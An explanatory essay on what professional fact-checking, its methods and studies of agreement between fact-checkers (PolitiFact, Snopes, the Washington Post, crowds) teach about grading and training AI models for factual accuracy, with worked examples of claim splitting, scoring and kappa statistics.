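# What professional fact-checking teaches about training and grading the factuality of AI models

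## How journalists check facts and how model answers are graded

Fact-checking means finding out whether statements of fact are true. American magazines made it a separate job in the 1920s. Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now do something similar. They grade their models' answers for factuality, meaning how far the checkable statements in a text are true. A person or another AI model reads the answer, looks for evidence and gives a score. The company may then use that score to train its next model, so grading errors can affect how that model behaves.

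Journalists use the word "fact-checking" for two different jobs. Graves and Amazeen (2019), in *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism*, call them internal and external fact-checking. Internal checkers correct a text before their own publication prints it. External checkers publish reports on statements that other people have made in public.

### Checking before publication

Time and The New Yorker opened the first checking departments, and other magazines gradually followed. Graves and Amazeen cite an estimate that the big American newsweeklies of the 1980s employed one checker for every three or four correspondents. Time and Newsweek closed their departments in 1996. Most daily newspapers never had a checking department and left the work to reporters and copy editors.

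A magazine checker starts with a colleague's draft and its source material. Nieman Storyboard's *How to work with fact checkers* (2025) advises writers to footnote the draft as they write so the checker can trace each statement to its source. The checking itself is slow. *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*, a 2002 lecture by Canby, the head of the magazine's checking department, describes it as taking the article apart and putting it back together. The checker confirms names and dates, and also reads a government report the writer relied on to see whether the writer understood it.

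Checkers then phone the people in the article and go over the information in their quotes. They never read out the quotes themselves, because people who dislike how they sound will say they meant something else. Until the mid-1990s, writers gave checkers books, clippings and phone numbers but kept their notes. The magazine began to require notes, tapes and transcripts as well after a long libel case over quotations in a profile by one of its writers, Janet Malcolm, whom a court cleared in 1994. Checkers still make the calls because notes can be wrong.

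Fact-checkers also look at reasoning. Canby told the Columbia Journalism Review that the harder part of the job is "fact-based opinions", where an argument may leave out something essential. Checkers produce a corrected article rather than a verdict or a score, and readers rarely learn what changed.

Canby recalls spending two months with a colleague checking excerpts from Neil Sheehan's book about the Vietnam War. The book's sources filled 25 filing cabinets in Sheehan's house, and the two checkers found nothing to fix. Checking a careful writer takes about as much work as checking a careless one, even though it turns up fewer errors.

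### Checking what someone has already said

Public, or external, fact-checking developed on the web. Snopes began debunking online rumours in 1995, FactCheck.org followed in 2003, and PolitiFact and the Washington Post Fact Checker started in 2007. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, cite a count of 439 independent projects in 111 countries as of May 2024. They interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents and found, as earlier researchers had, that fact-checkers follow much the same routine: choose a claim, look for evidence, decide on a verdict and write it up.

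A June 2026 case from Iowa's Senate race illustrates the routine. The Republican candidate, Ashley Hinson, ran an advertisement accusing the Democrat, Josh Turek, of supporting "sex changes for kids". McCullough (2026), in *Iowa Senate race*, checked the accusation for PolitiFact.

Fact-checkers first decide which statements are worth checking. PolitiFact's staff look for them in speeches, advertisements, interviews and social media. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) lists the questions they ask about each statement, including whether it rests on a verifiable fact, whether it is significant, whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether an ordinary person would hear it and wonder if it was true.

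Next the writer contacts the speaker. PolitiFact requires this step, according to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, an archived comparison of three American outlets. The burden of proof lies with whoever made the claim. FactCheck.org follows the same rule, and its *Our Process* (2025) adds that staff drop a claim if the speaker's evidence holds up. Sometimes there is no obvious speaker to contact. *Spencer Pratt didn’t receive zero votes in LA ballot drop* (McCullough, 2026) traces viral posts about a mayoral election to a lag in a media outlet's automated data, which had briefly shown a candidate gaining no votes from an update of about 24,000.

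Checkers prefer to work from the original document. Hinson's ad rested on Turek's vote against a state law, so checkers could settle the matter by reading the law. It dealt with schools notifying parents and neither authorised nor regulated medical care for minors. The fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed also preferred original documents, and one avoided citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation". When no document answers the question, checkers turn to officials or academics, though outlets differ on this. Glenn Kessler, who for years wrote the Washington Post's fact-checking column, told the researcher Lucas Graves that he preferred not to consult subject experts and trusted his own experience of covering Washington.

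At PolitiFact, the writer recommends a rating, but a panel of at least three editors decides it, choosing from six labels that range from True to Pants on Fire. Ballotpedia reports that Graves sat in on 25 of these meetings and found that two of three editors had to agree, though usually all three did. Most meetings took 10 to 15 minutes, but a few lasted hours. A journalist at The Atlanta Journal-Constitution who watched one such panel, nicknamed "the tribunal", noted that the editors could also send a story back for more research. PolitiFact rated Hinson's claim False.

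FactCheck.org, a public fact-checking outlet that gives no ratings, also does magazine-style checking on its own stories before they appear. In most cases, four people who had no part in the reporting review each story, and one of them is a fact-checker who goes through it word by word.

PolitiFact publishes the article with its sources so that readers can retrace the work. If the article turns out to contain a mistake, PolitiFact adds an editor's note. If the mistake is serious, the panel meets again and may change the rating. PolitiFact's *Corrections and Updates* lists 705 checks. One is of President Trump's statement in February 2026 that the crime rate was at its lowest since 1900, which PolitiFact rates Half True.

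### The Code of Principles

A code holds these outlets to a common method. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), an umbrella body at the journalism nonprofit the Poynter Institute, adopted it after consulting fact-checkers around the world. The British outlet Full Fact helped develop it in 2016, according to its *International networks*. When an outlet applies for the network's badge, independent assessors judge it against 31 criteria, and an advisory board reviews their assessment. Outlets cannot join if a state, party or politician controls their editorial work.

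IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* sets out five promises that signatories make. They promise to be non-partisan, which means applying one standard of evidence to everyone, not concentrating on one side, and taking no policy positions on the issues they check. They promise to describe their sources in enough detail for a reader to repeat the work. They promise to disclose who funds and runs them. They promise to publish their method, from choosing what to check to correcting mistakes. Finally, they promise to correct their mistakes openly and try to make sure that people who saw the wrong version also see the corrected one.

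Some of the detailed criteria are strict enough to use as instructions. A signatory must check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. It must use primary sources where suitable ones are available and explain its use of secondary sources where they are not. Its article must include the evidence that appears to support the claim as well as the evidence against it. It should try to reach the speaker, but it need not delay the check if the speaker fails to reply, and it may still judge the original words if the speaker later adds caveats.

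All of this concerns procedure. The code prescribes no rating scale and does not test whether two signatories would reach the same verdict on the same claim. An outlet can comply fully and still get things wrong, which is presumably why the code covers corrections at such length.

### Grading a model's answer

Grading a model's answer usually takes four steps. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what PolitiFact is, and it replies that PolitiFact is a fact-checking website that Bill Adair founded at the Washington Post in 2007, and that it rates statements on a six-point scale from True to Pants on Fire.

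The first step is to split the answer into atomic claims, each of which asserts one thing and can be understood on its own. The second is to look for evidence on each claim, and the third is to give each claim a label, or verdict. The result for this answer might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact is a fact-checking website | Adair describes it that way | True |
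| Bill Adair founded PolitiFact | Ballotpedia names Adair and Matthew Waite | True, if incomplete |
| PolitiFact began in 2007 | Ballotpedia gives the same year | True |
| PolitiFact began at the Washington Post | It began at the St. Petersburg Times | False |
| PolitiFact's scale has six ratings | Adair lists six | True |
| The scale runs from True to Pants on Fire | Adair lists them in that order | True |

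The last step combines the labels into a score. The simplest rule divides the number of true claims by the total number of claims, which gives 5/6, or 83%. A stricter rule fails the whole answer for a single error. A third weights each claim by importance, so that a wrong newspaper could lower the score more than a wrong year. Even under the simplest rule, small judgements can change the score a lot. If a grader objects to the missing co-founder and marks the second claim false, the score falls to 4/6, or 67%.

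People or machines can do most of this work. A developer may pay raters to search the web and label claims according to a rubric, a set of written rules for grading. Or it may give the same rubric to an AI judge, a language model used in place of the rater. A model usually does the tedious work of splitting an answer into claims, and the final step is arithmetic. Developers often combine the two approaches, with an AI judge labelling every claim and people checking a sample.

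Outside testers use both human and automated grading. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and researchers from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. NPR then reviewed the chatbots' replies using NewsGuard's fact-check documents. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes an automated test by the startup Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and had its own AI model grade the replies. Specialists in foreign affairs and geopolitics helped Forum AI build the model. Forum AI's co-founder, Brown, complained that AI companies "are essentially grading their own homework".

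Forum AI's results also show how much the rule for combining separate checks matters. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers to election questions failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the same answers contained at least one factual error. A reader who saw only the first figure would think the chatbots far less accurate than they were.

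An AI judge that checks facts is doing a fact-checker's job, and it can do it badly. Abels (2023), in *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*, tested the ChatGPT of that time on 40 claims that PolitiFact had already rated, and it gave the same rating for half of them. Models have improved enormously since then, but they still need good evidence. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes research in which web search improved models' verdicts unevenly, while summaries of PolitiFact's own articles improved them dramatically. However, those summaries more or less contain the answer, and nobody has written such an article for most sentences in a fresh chatbot reply.

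Developers use the scores to compare models and to help decide whether a new one is ready for release. They also use them in training as a reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. A comparison between two models can still be accurate despite a fair number of grading errors if they affect both models equally. Errors are a bigger problem in training, because a model can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly approves.

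### A few doubtful claims, or all of them

Public fact-checkers choose which claims to check, and they check few. Outlets that answered a 2018 survey reported in *Border Patrol* (Singer, 2021) produced about 16 fact-checks a month on average, though only 34 of the 161 people on the mailing list took part. Fact-checkers also look for statements that sound doubtful. Of the 705 checks on PolitiFact's corrections list, 352, or about half, are rated False or Pants on Fire, and 47 are rated True. Corrected checks may not be typical of everything PolitiFact publishes, but we would expect this skew if a newsroom picks statements because they sound doubtful.

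Some tests of chatbots also start from claims already known to be false. Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors in the first five months. For instance, most of the models it asked mistook an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window for a real one. NPR also based its questions on known falsehoods. Tests like these are a good way to find out whether a chatbot repeats a particular false claim, but they don't estimate how much of an ordinary answer is wrong.

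A grader who wants that estimate has to judge everything in the answer, including the true but uninteresting parts. This is closer to the magazine checker's job, but the magazine checker can read the writer's notes and call the writer. A chatbot has no reporting notes, and if the grader asks it where a statement came from, its reply also needs checking.

Because most claims are true, a rater who wrongly flags even a small share of them can also raise more false alarms than the number of errors caught. If, for illustration, each answer behind Forum AI's 36% made ten claims and errors fell independently, about 4.4% of the claims would be false, or 44 in every 1,000. A rater who marked everything true would be right 956 times out of 1,000 while catching no false claims. A much better rater, who caught all 44 false claims but wrongly flagged 5% of the true ones, would raise 48 false alarms, so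 more than half of the reported errors would not be errors. With 1,000 claims from a newsroom, half of them false, the same rater would raise 25 false alarms and catch 500 false claims.

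## How far professional fact-checkers agree, and why they differ

The false-alarm figures above depend on knowing which claims are false. In practice, developers test raters against a gold label, the verdict treated as correct, which is itself somebody's judgement. If two experienced fact-checkers would give the same claim different verdicts, a rater can lose marks for a reasonable answer, and training can push a model towards one checker's habits. Researchers comparing professional fact-checkers have sometimes found almost complete agreement and sometimes surprisingly little, partly because they counted agreement in different ways.

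### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters label the same 100 claims from a chatbot's answers. They agree that 88 are true and 4 are false, and they disagree on the other 8, so their raw agreement is 92%.

Two raters who never read the claims could agree almost as often. If the 8 disagreements are evenly divided, each rater says true 92 times and false 8 times. Two raters who assigned labels at random at those rates would both say true on 0.92 × 0.92, or 84.6%, of the claims and both say false on 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.6%, so they would agree on about 85% by chance.

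Chance-corrected agreement takes this luck out. The usual measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.920 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Kappa is low here because most of the claims are true. If the raters instead both said true for 46 of 100 claims, both said false for 46, and again split on 8, raw agreement would still be 92%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.84. The 8 disagreements matter more in the first set because so few of its claims are false. Each rater flagged 8 claims as false there, and the other rater agreed about only 4 of them. That is a problem for a developer who wants to find errors, however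 many true claims the raters agree on.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) had two coders decide whether each of 513 statements from PolitiFact also appeared in a Washington Post database. The coders agreed on 92.8% of them, close to the figure in the example, but their chance-corrected agreement was 0.80. Nearly a quarter of the statements were missing from the database, so "no" was a common answer and less of the agreement was due to chance than in the example.

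Markowitz and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa and gives the same 0.46 for the 100 claims in the first example. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of fact-checking by paid crowds, explains when each measure fits. Cohen's kappa works only for pairs of raters. Fleiss' kappa handles more raters but treats the labels as unordered categories, so a disagreement between True and Mostly True counts as much as one between True and False. Alpha handles any number of raters and can give less weight to disagreements between nearby labels on an ordered scale.

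Researchers often call kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, gives these bands and treats a kappa of about 0.5 as a reasonable target when there are several possible labels. The bands are only a convention, and labels with moderate agreement may still be too unreliable to train a model on.

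Some researchers think kappa is too harsh when most items have the same label. *Factorization of Fact-Checks for Low Resource Indian Languages* (2021) reports what statisticians call the paradoxes of kappa, where raters agree on nearly everything and still get a low score. It uses another measure, Gwet's AC1, which assumes less agreement by chance when one label dominates. AC1 for the 100 claims in the first example would be about 0.91. Kappa is the more useful warning for a grader looking for rare errors, but it is safest to publish the underlying counts (88, 4 and 8) so that readers can calculate either measure.

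### Two outlets, one statement

The best-known comparison is Chloe Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), which compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The Post gives true statements a Geppetto Checkmark and less accurate ones one to four Pinocchios. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) later reused the data and gives the counts. Lim collected 1,178 PolitiFact checks and 325 Post checks of statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Only 77 statements appeared in both sets, about a quarter of the Post's checks and under 7% of PolitiFact's.

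The outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but they agreed much less often in the middle of the scale, around Half True and Mostly False. Lim suggests that this is partly because politicians are deliberately ambiguous.

The two agreement figures cited for this work come from different versions of it. The abstract of the 2017 draft, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted under the heading *Checking how fact-checkers check?*, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 and describes it as much lower than social scientists would accept in their own coding. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) cites 0.47 from the published article. The published abstract is also milder, saying that fact-checkers disagree "more often than one might suppose", where the draft reported "little agreement" in the ratings.

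The draft got more press than the article, mostly for its claim that 14 of 70 shared statements, or 20%, had received completely opposite ratings. The journalism institute Poynter (2017) went through the draft's tables and found no such case. Lim had put both outlets' ratings on five-point scales, and no statement had a 1 from one outlet and a 4 or 5 from the other. The "opposites" appeared only after Lim split each scale in two. Lim grouped PolitiFact's True, Mostly True and Half True with the Post's checkmark, One Pinocchio and Two Pinocchios, and put all other ratings in a second group.

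Splitting a rating scale in the middle can make neighbouring ratings count as opposite verdicts. In four cases, PolitiFact rated a claim Mostly False and the Post gave it Two Pinocchios. In three more, PolitiFact chose Half True and the Post gave Three Pinocchios. These seven cases make up almost half of the 15 disagreements that Poynter counted under this method.

Both outlets objected to the way Lim matched the scales. Glenn Kessler of the Post told Poynter there was a "fuzzy line" between Two and Three Pinocchios that the study failed to capture. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, called the matching "overly rigid". Holan thought One Pinocchio could correspond to either Mostly True or Half True, and Two Pinocchios to either Half True or Mostly False.

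If the Washington Post's One Pinocchio can mean two different PolitiFact ratings, then nobody can convert one outlet's verdicts into the other's without rereading the articles. Different ratings therefore don't necessarily mean that the fact-checkers contradict each other, but the mismatch is still a problem for a developer who wants to pool their verdicts into one set of gold labels.

### Coarser questions, higher agreement

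Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, got a very different result when she studied campaign advertisements. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* tabulates 53 claims from 2008 and 97 from 2012, each checked by at least two of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Post. Agreement was between 95% and 100% for every combination of outlets. Amazeen also reported high consistency in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, a reply to Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler, who thought fact-checkers' methods were too unscientific to be worth keeping.

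Amazeen treated all degrees of inaccuracy alike, so two outlets counted as agreeing even if one called an ad slightly misleading and the other called it an outrageous lie. Amazeen told Poynter that this was deliberate, because earlier work had shown little correspondence between PolitiFact's scale and the Post's.

Some of this agreement could be due to chance, because fact-checkers pick dubious claims. Amazeen (2012) found in *Blind Spots* that more than three in four of the claims fact-checkers had assessed in 2008 ads were inaccurate to some degree. If the share were exactly three in four, labels assigned at random in that proportion would agree 62.5% of the time, and 95% raw agreement would still give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.87. Chance would explain much more of the agreement only if nearly all the claims they both checked were inaccurate.

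The coarse question probably matters more. Allen and colleagues cite another comparison by Amazeen, of FactCheck.org and PolitiFact in 2008, which used graded scales and found a correlation of 0.66 (1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated). For the same campaign, Amazeen found near-total agreement on whether claims were inaccurate but much looser agreement on how inaccurate they were.

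Advertisements may also be easier to compare than other political material, because two outlets that check the same sentence from an ad are at least assessing the same claim. Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015), in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, compared the same three outlets by subject instead. They read what the outlets had published about whether climate change is real, how much influence racism has and what the national debt will lead to, and found substantial differences in both the questions and the answers. According to Lee and colleagues, the outlets agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had looked at racism. Whether the national debt is dangerous depends partly on forecasts and on how much risk a country should accept, so the outlets may have differed more in the questions they took up than in how they read the evidence.

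Markowitz and colleagues tried to separate choosing a statement from rating it. The Post tried to record every false or misleading claim Donald Trump made in his first term, and it listed 30,573. PolitiFact checked far fewer claims and rated 513 Half True or worse. The coders found 397 of those 513 (77.4%) in the Post's database. That is much more overlap than Lim found, but no outlet normally tries to catch everything, as the Post did. In President Biden's first 100 days, 6 of PolitiFact's 11 comparable statements also appeared in the Post's list.

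The researchers could directly compare the two outlets' severity ratings for 109 statements, and the correlation was 0.45. The outlets agreed almost perfectly on statements PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the Post's Pinocchio ratings for statements PolitiFact rated Half True looked close to random. For example, Trump once claimed to have won awards for environmental protection. PolitiFact rated the claim Half True because he had received an award for donating land in New York State, while the Post gave it Four Pinocchios.

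Markowitz and colleagues conclude that the outlets agreed almost completely on the basic question of whether a statement was true or false. The main comparison cannot establish that, because the Post's database held only false and misleading statements. Any statement in it was bound to "agree" with a PolitiFact rating of Half True or worse. The researchers knew this and ran other checks:

- They searched the database for the 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, and found one.
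- They took 100 PolitiFact checks at random and looked for them elsewhere. Snopes had covered 8 and FactCheck.org 21, with no disagreement about truth.
- All four researchers checked 10 statements themselves without using any fact-checker's work. They agreed unanimously on 8, and on the other 2 one of the four was unsure.

These results all support the same conclusion, but the numbers are small. The search for the 64 statements also relied on exact wording, so it would have missed a statement the Post had recorded in slightly different words.

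### 749 matching claims and one contradiction

Lee and colleagues collected all 22,349 fact-checks that Snopes and PolitiFact published between January 2016 and August 2022, and used software to find pairs about the same claim. The software compared the words in the two outlets' summaries, giving more weight to rare words, and matched those that were similar enough. It found a PolitiFact match for 749 of Snopes's 11,639 claims.

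The two outlets gave the same rating in 521 cases (69.6%) and different ratings in the other 228. The researchers then read all 228 pairs to find out why.

| Reason for the difference | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more kinds of rating | 98 | Snopes uses labels such as Miscaptioned, Scam and Satire, which PolitiFact does not have |
| The outlets focused on different things | 59 | On a supposed 21% pay raise for Congress, Snopes said False; PolitiFact said Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up |
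| The claims were not quite the same | 57 | Snopes rated "five people died" in the January 6 Capitol riot True; PolitiFact rated "only one person died" False |
| The outlets checked at different times | 13 | Snopes called a rumour about the rapper DMX and a COVID-19 vaccine Unproven; three days later PolitiFact called it False |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 | The outlets disagreed about what Ben Carson had said on voter fraud |

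The single contradiction concerned a 2014 column in which Ben Carson, who later joined Trump's cabinet, wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose his citizenship and be deported. Years later, posts said Carson wanted this for illegal immigrants who vote. Neither fact-checker disputed what the column said, but they interpreted "anyone" differently. Snopes took it to mean illegal immigrants and rated the posts Mostly True. PolitiFact pointed out that it could include any American and rated them Mostly False.

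The striking result of one contradiction in 749 pairs is easy to overstate, because the matching software was fairly crude. When the researchers tested it on Lim's hand-labelled data, only 75% of the pairs it matched were real matches, and it found 69% of the real matches. The researchers found 57 mismatches by checking the pairs with different ratings by hand, but they didn't check the 521 pairs with identical ratings. Some of those must be mismatches too, about 130 if the 75% figure holds for this data. Removing all the mismatches would leave roughly 560 real pairs, of which about 70% would still have identical ratings, so the mismatches affect the sample size more than the rate of agreement.

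Sorting the differing verdicts by cause also required judgement. The researchers knew both verdicts when they looked for an explanation, and they discussed hard cases until they all agreed. Someone stricter might count some of the 59 differences in focus as disagreements. For example, PolitiFact thought the rise in office budgets made the pay-raise claim slightly less false and Snopes did not, which is a mild difference of opinion about what the claim means.

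Snopes and PolitiFact also did not always work independently. PolitiFact's article on DMX, for example, cited the earlier Snopes check. The American Press Institute has noted that fact-checkers readily link to and cite one another's reporting. This is good journalism, but it means two matching verdicts may rest on the same research.

Merging neighbouring ratings removes few of the differences between the two outlets. When Lee and colleagues combined True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False, the number of disagreements fell only from 228 to 193. They reconciled the outlets' ratings mostly by reading the articles.

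### Three checkers, the same articles

Allen and colleagues removed several of these complications in advance. They hired three professional fact-checkers from the freelancing site Upwork, with more than 2,000 logged hours of fact-checking between them, and gave all three the same 207 articles. Facebook had supplied these, favouring articles that had spread widely, dealt with civic or health topics, or been flagged as suspicious by its software. The checkers read each article, researched its central claim and chose from the same labels: true, misleading, false or not sure. They also scored each article on seven scales for qualities such as accuracy and reliability, and the researchers averaged the seven scores.

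The checkers began with a trial of 20 articles, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers gave them feedback and had them discuss their larger disagreements, which turned out to be "real, reasoned disagreements, rather than misunderstandings or sloppiness". The checkers then assessed the remaining articles without talking to each other.

All three fact-checkers gave the same label to 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three gave different labels to the remaining 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. Their average scores correlated at 0.62, and the correlation was lower for political articles (0.56) than for the rest (0.69).

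Agreement was also low among four experienced journalists who checked the same articles as the three freelancers. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another. When the researchers averaged each group's scores, the two averages correlated at 0.81, so the groups' overall judgments were similar even though individual checkers differed quite a lot.

Averaging also explains the study's best-known result. Allen and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to rate the articles from the headline and opening sentence alone, with no research. Each person rated 20 articles, spending about 36 seconds on each. The researchers averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When group members could see which outlet had published the article, the average rating of eight people correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. This was not significantly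 different from the 0.62 correlation between individual fact-checkers. Groups that couldn't see the outlet's name needed twelve people to reach a similar level. With 22 people who saw the name, the correlation reached 0.66.

So a small crowd agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as they agreed with each other. This comparison somewhat favors the crowd, because its ratings were compared with the average of three checkers, which is steadier than any one person's scores. If a fourth checker agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with one another, that checker's scores would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. Even the crowd of 22 did slightly worse than that, though its result is still impressive for people who had read two sentences.

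The crowd also did worse on articles that divided the professionals. Allen and colleagues paired true articles with ones that were not, and measured how often a large crowd scored the true one higher. The crowd did so at least 90% of the time on articles the fact-checkers had rated unanimously, but only 74% to 78% of the time on articles that had split them.

A single untrained person is less reliable than a crowd. Allen and colleagues note that individuals often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well. The crowd workers in *In Crowd Veritas* barely agreed with one another, with alpha values mostly between −0.02 and 0.1. These values understate their agreement, because the researchers calculated alpha separately for each level of truth, which leaves little real variation for workers to agree about. Even so, a developer who pays one rater per claim gets none of the benefit of averaging.

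### Why the studies seem to clash

The raw agreement rates are much closer than you would expect from one contradiction in 749 and a kappa of 0.38. In Allen's study, a randomly chosen pair of checkers gave the same label about 63% of the time (all of the 49.3% of cases where three checkers agreed, plus a third of the 42.0% where only two did). Snopes and PolitiFact gave the same rating 70% of the time.

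Lee and colleagues looked for a reason behind each disagreement and didn't count it as a contradiction if they found one, whereas Allen and colleagues counted every difference. Reconciling verdicts afterwards shows whether two checkers believe incompatible things about the world. Developers who train a model on the labels need to know whether a second checker would produce the same label, because the model receives only the score and not the rater's reason for it. Having checkers label independently on one scale measures this.

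Allen's checkers agreed no more closely than two newsrooms with different scales, even though they rated the same articles with the same labels. One likely reason is that each checker decided what an article's central claim was. Two people could read the same story, pick different claims and both be right, much like Snopes and PolitiFact on the Capitol riot. Another likely reason is that checkers drew the line between misleading and false in different places, since that line depends on how bad an error has to be before the whole article counts as false.

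Allen's checkers probably had harder material as well. Statements that two newsrooms both choose to check tend to be prominent, and both newsrooms thought they could reach a verdict. Facebook's software picked articles with no guarantee that a checker could reach one. Newsrooms also have editors. PolitiFact's panels argue over a rating before publication, while Allen's checkers submitted their first judgement. If someone went through the disagreements among Allen's checkers one by one, as Lee's team did for the newsrooms, they would quite possibly find that many had similar explanations.

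### What a rubric can settle in advance

Nearly all the causes of disagreement that Lee and colleagues found come from choices that somebody could make before rating starts. Two newsrooms have no reason to coordinate these choices, but a developer can write them into a rubric that every rater follows.

Giving all raters the same labels, with a definition and an example for each, deals with the 98 cases that came from different scales. Giving them one exact claim instead of a topic or an article deals with the 57 pairs that were not really about the same thing. Having everyone judge a claim as of the same date (the reference time), using evidence from up to that date, would handle the 13 timing cases. All raters would then give the DMX vaccine rumour the same label, either Unproven or False.

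The 59 differences in focus are harder to resolve. A rubric could require raters to judge what the words literally assert and to record any related fact in a separate note. Raters would then mark the claim of a 21% pay raise false, because lawmakers' salaries had not changed since 2009, and mention the office budgets in the note. The people who write a rubric can't foresee every such case, but they can add rulings as new ones turn up, which is roughly how a newsroom builds precedents.

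A rule can also make raters agree without making them right. If a rubric told raters to mark every claim false unless they found an official document, they might agree very well, which would raise kappa, but reject many true claims.

Some disagreement would remain even with a good rubric. In *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020), two annotators used the same PolitiFact articles and the same labels to judge claims that PolitiFact had checked. Sharing evidence should raise agreement, and their alpha of 0.64 was well above the 0.38 in Allen's study, but it was still far from 1. They agreed less, at 0.44, about which sentences in the article supported the verdict.

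Medical experts agreed less in *Decide less, communicate more*. Five of them judged the same five claims from the same research abstracts, and agreement stayed low even after several rounds of improving the task. The sample is tiny, and 20 of the 25 judgements were that no abstract was relevant, so the low agreement is partly the lopsided-label problem again. All five experts gave that answer for three of the claims, but they disagreed about whether the abstracts were relevant to the other two. Giving people the same evidence doesn't help much if they disagree about which claims it is relevant to. Experts who checked claims for *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, also had low agreement, with an alpha of 0.39.

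Once the avoidable causes are removed, most of the remaining disagreement has three sources. Some words have two reasonable readings, like Carson's "anyone". Some evidence is strong enough for one careful person but too weak for another. And some claims are partly right, so raters have to decide whether the wrong part makes the whole claim wrong. Splitting an answer into atomic claims should help most with the partly right ones, since the right and wrong parts can get separate labels. It doesn't help with ambiguous words, because two raters who read "anyone" differently can both follow the rubric perfectly and still give opposite verdicts.

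## What counts as a checkable claim

In 57 of the differing verdicts that Lee and colleagues sorted, the two outlets had judged slightly different claims. Before a developer can give every rater the same claim, someone has to decide which parts of an answer are claims and where each claim begins and ends.

### Statements that evidence can settle

A checkable claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. "PolitiFact began in 1907" is checkable even though it is false, because records show that PolitiFact began in 2007. Graves and Amazeen note that fact-checkers generally aim to check separate factual statements, not opinions.

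Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, list 15 kinds of statement that they consider uncheckable. Some are easy to spot, such as questions, commands and tautologies ("All bachelors are unmarried"). They also include value judgements, because nothing in the world measures whether Rembrandt's paintings are better than Picasso's, and opinions, for much the same reason. They include vague statements because nobody can say what would make them true. For example, PolitiFact checked Donald Trump's statement that he had been tougher on Russia than Barack Obama, but there is no agreed measure of toughness.

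Predictions are uncheckable for a different reason. Nieminen and Sankari rely on the correspondence theory of truth, under which a statement is true if it matches some state of affairs. Even a well-founded prediction can't be checked this way yet, because the state of affairs it describes is still in the future.

A grader can often find a checkable claim inside an uncheckable sentence. "Damn the government for cutting pensions!" contains the claim that the government has cut pensions. A grader can't check the prediction "inflation will fall next year" but can check whether the central bank has forecast a fall. When PolitiFact assessed a statement that crime in Germany was "way up", it checked only whether crime was rising. It was not, so PolitiFact didn't have to decide how large a rise counts as "way up".

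Sentences that begin "There is no evidence that..." are common in fact-checks and in chatbot answers. Such a statement is checkable because one good piece of evidence would show it to be false. Nobody can prove it, though, as a commentary from AEI, an American think tank, points out, because nobody can search all the information that exists.

### Uscinski and Butler's objection

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Uscinski and Butler argued that fact-checkers routinely rate statements they cannot properly check. They objected to single ratings for statements containing several facts, to ratings of predictions, and to how fact-checkers handle causal claims. They thought these problems came from a mistaken belief that facts are unambiguous and therefore not open to real political debate.

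A single rating for a statement that makes several claims can hide which of them are true. Senator Amy Klobuchar said that millions of Americans needed mental healthcare, that Iowa had only 64 public mental healthcare beds, and that the count was similar across the country. PolitiFact rated the whole statement Mostly True. Nieminen and Sankari checked the three claims separately and found that the first was true and the second depended on how one counts beds. The third looked doubtful, because Iowa had about 2 beds per 100,000 people and the national figure was 11.7.

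Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and had given no numbers for some of their criticisms. Amazeen also pointed to the high agreement between the main outlets. Uscinski (2015) answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that fact-checkers with the same political bias would also agree, and that Amazeen had ignored the problem of checking predictions and causal claims.

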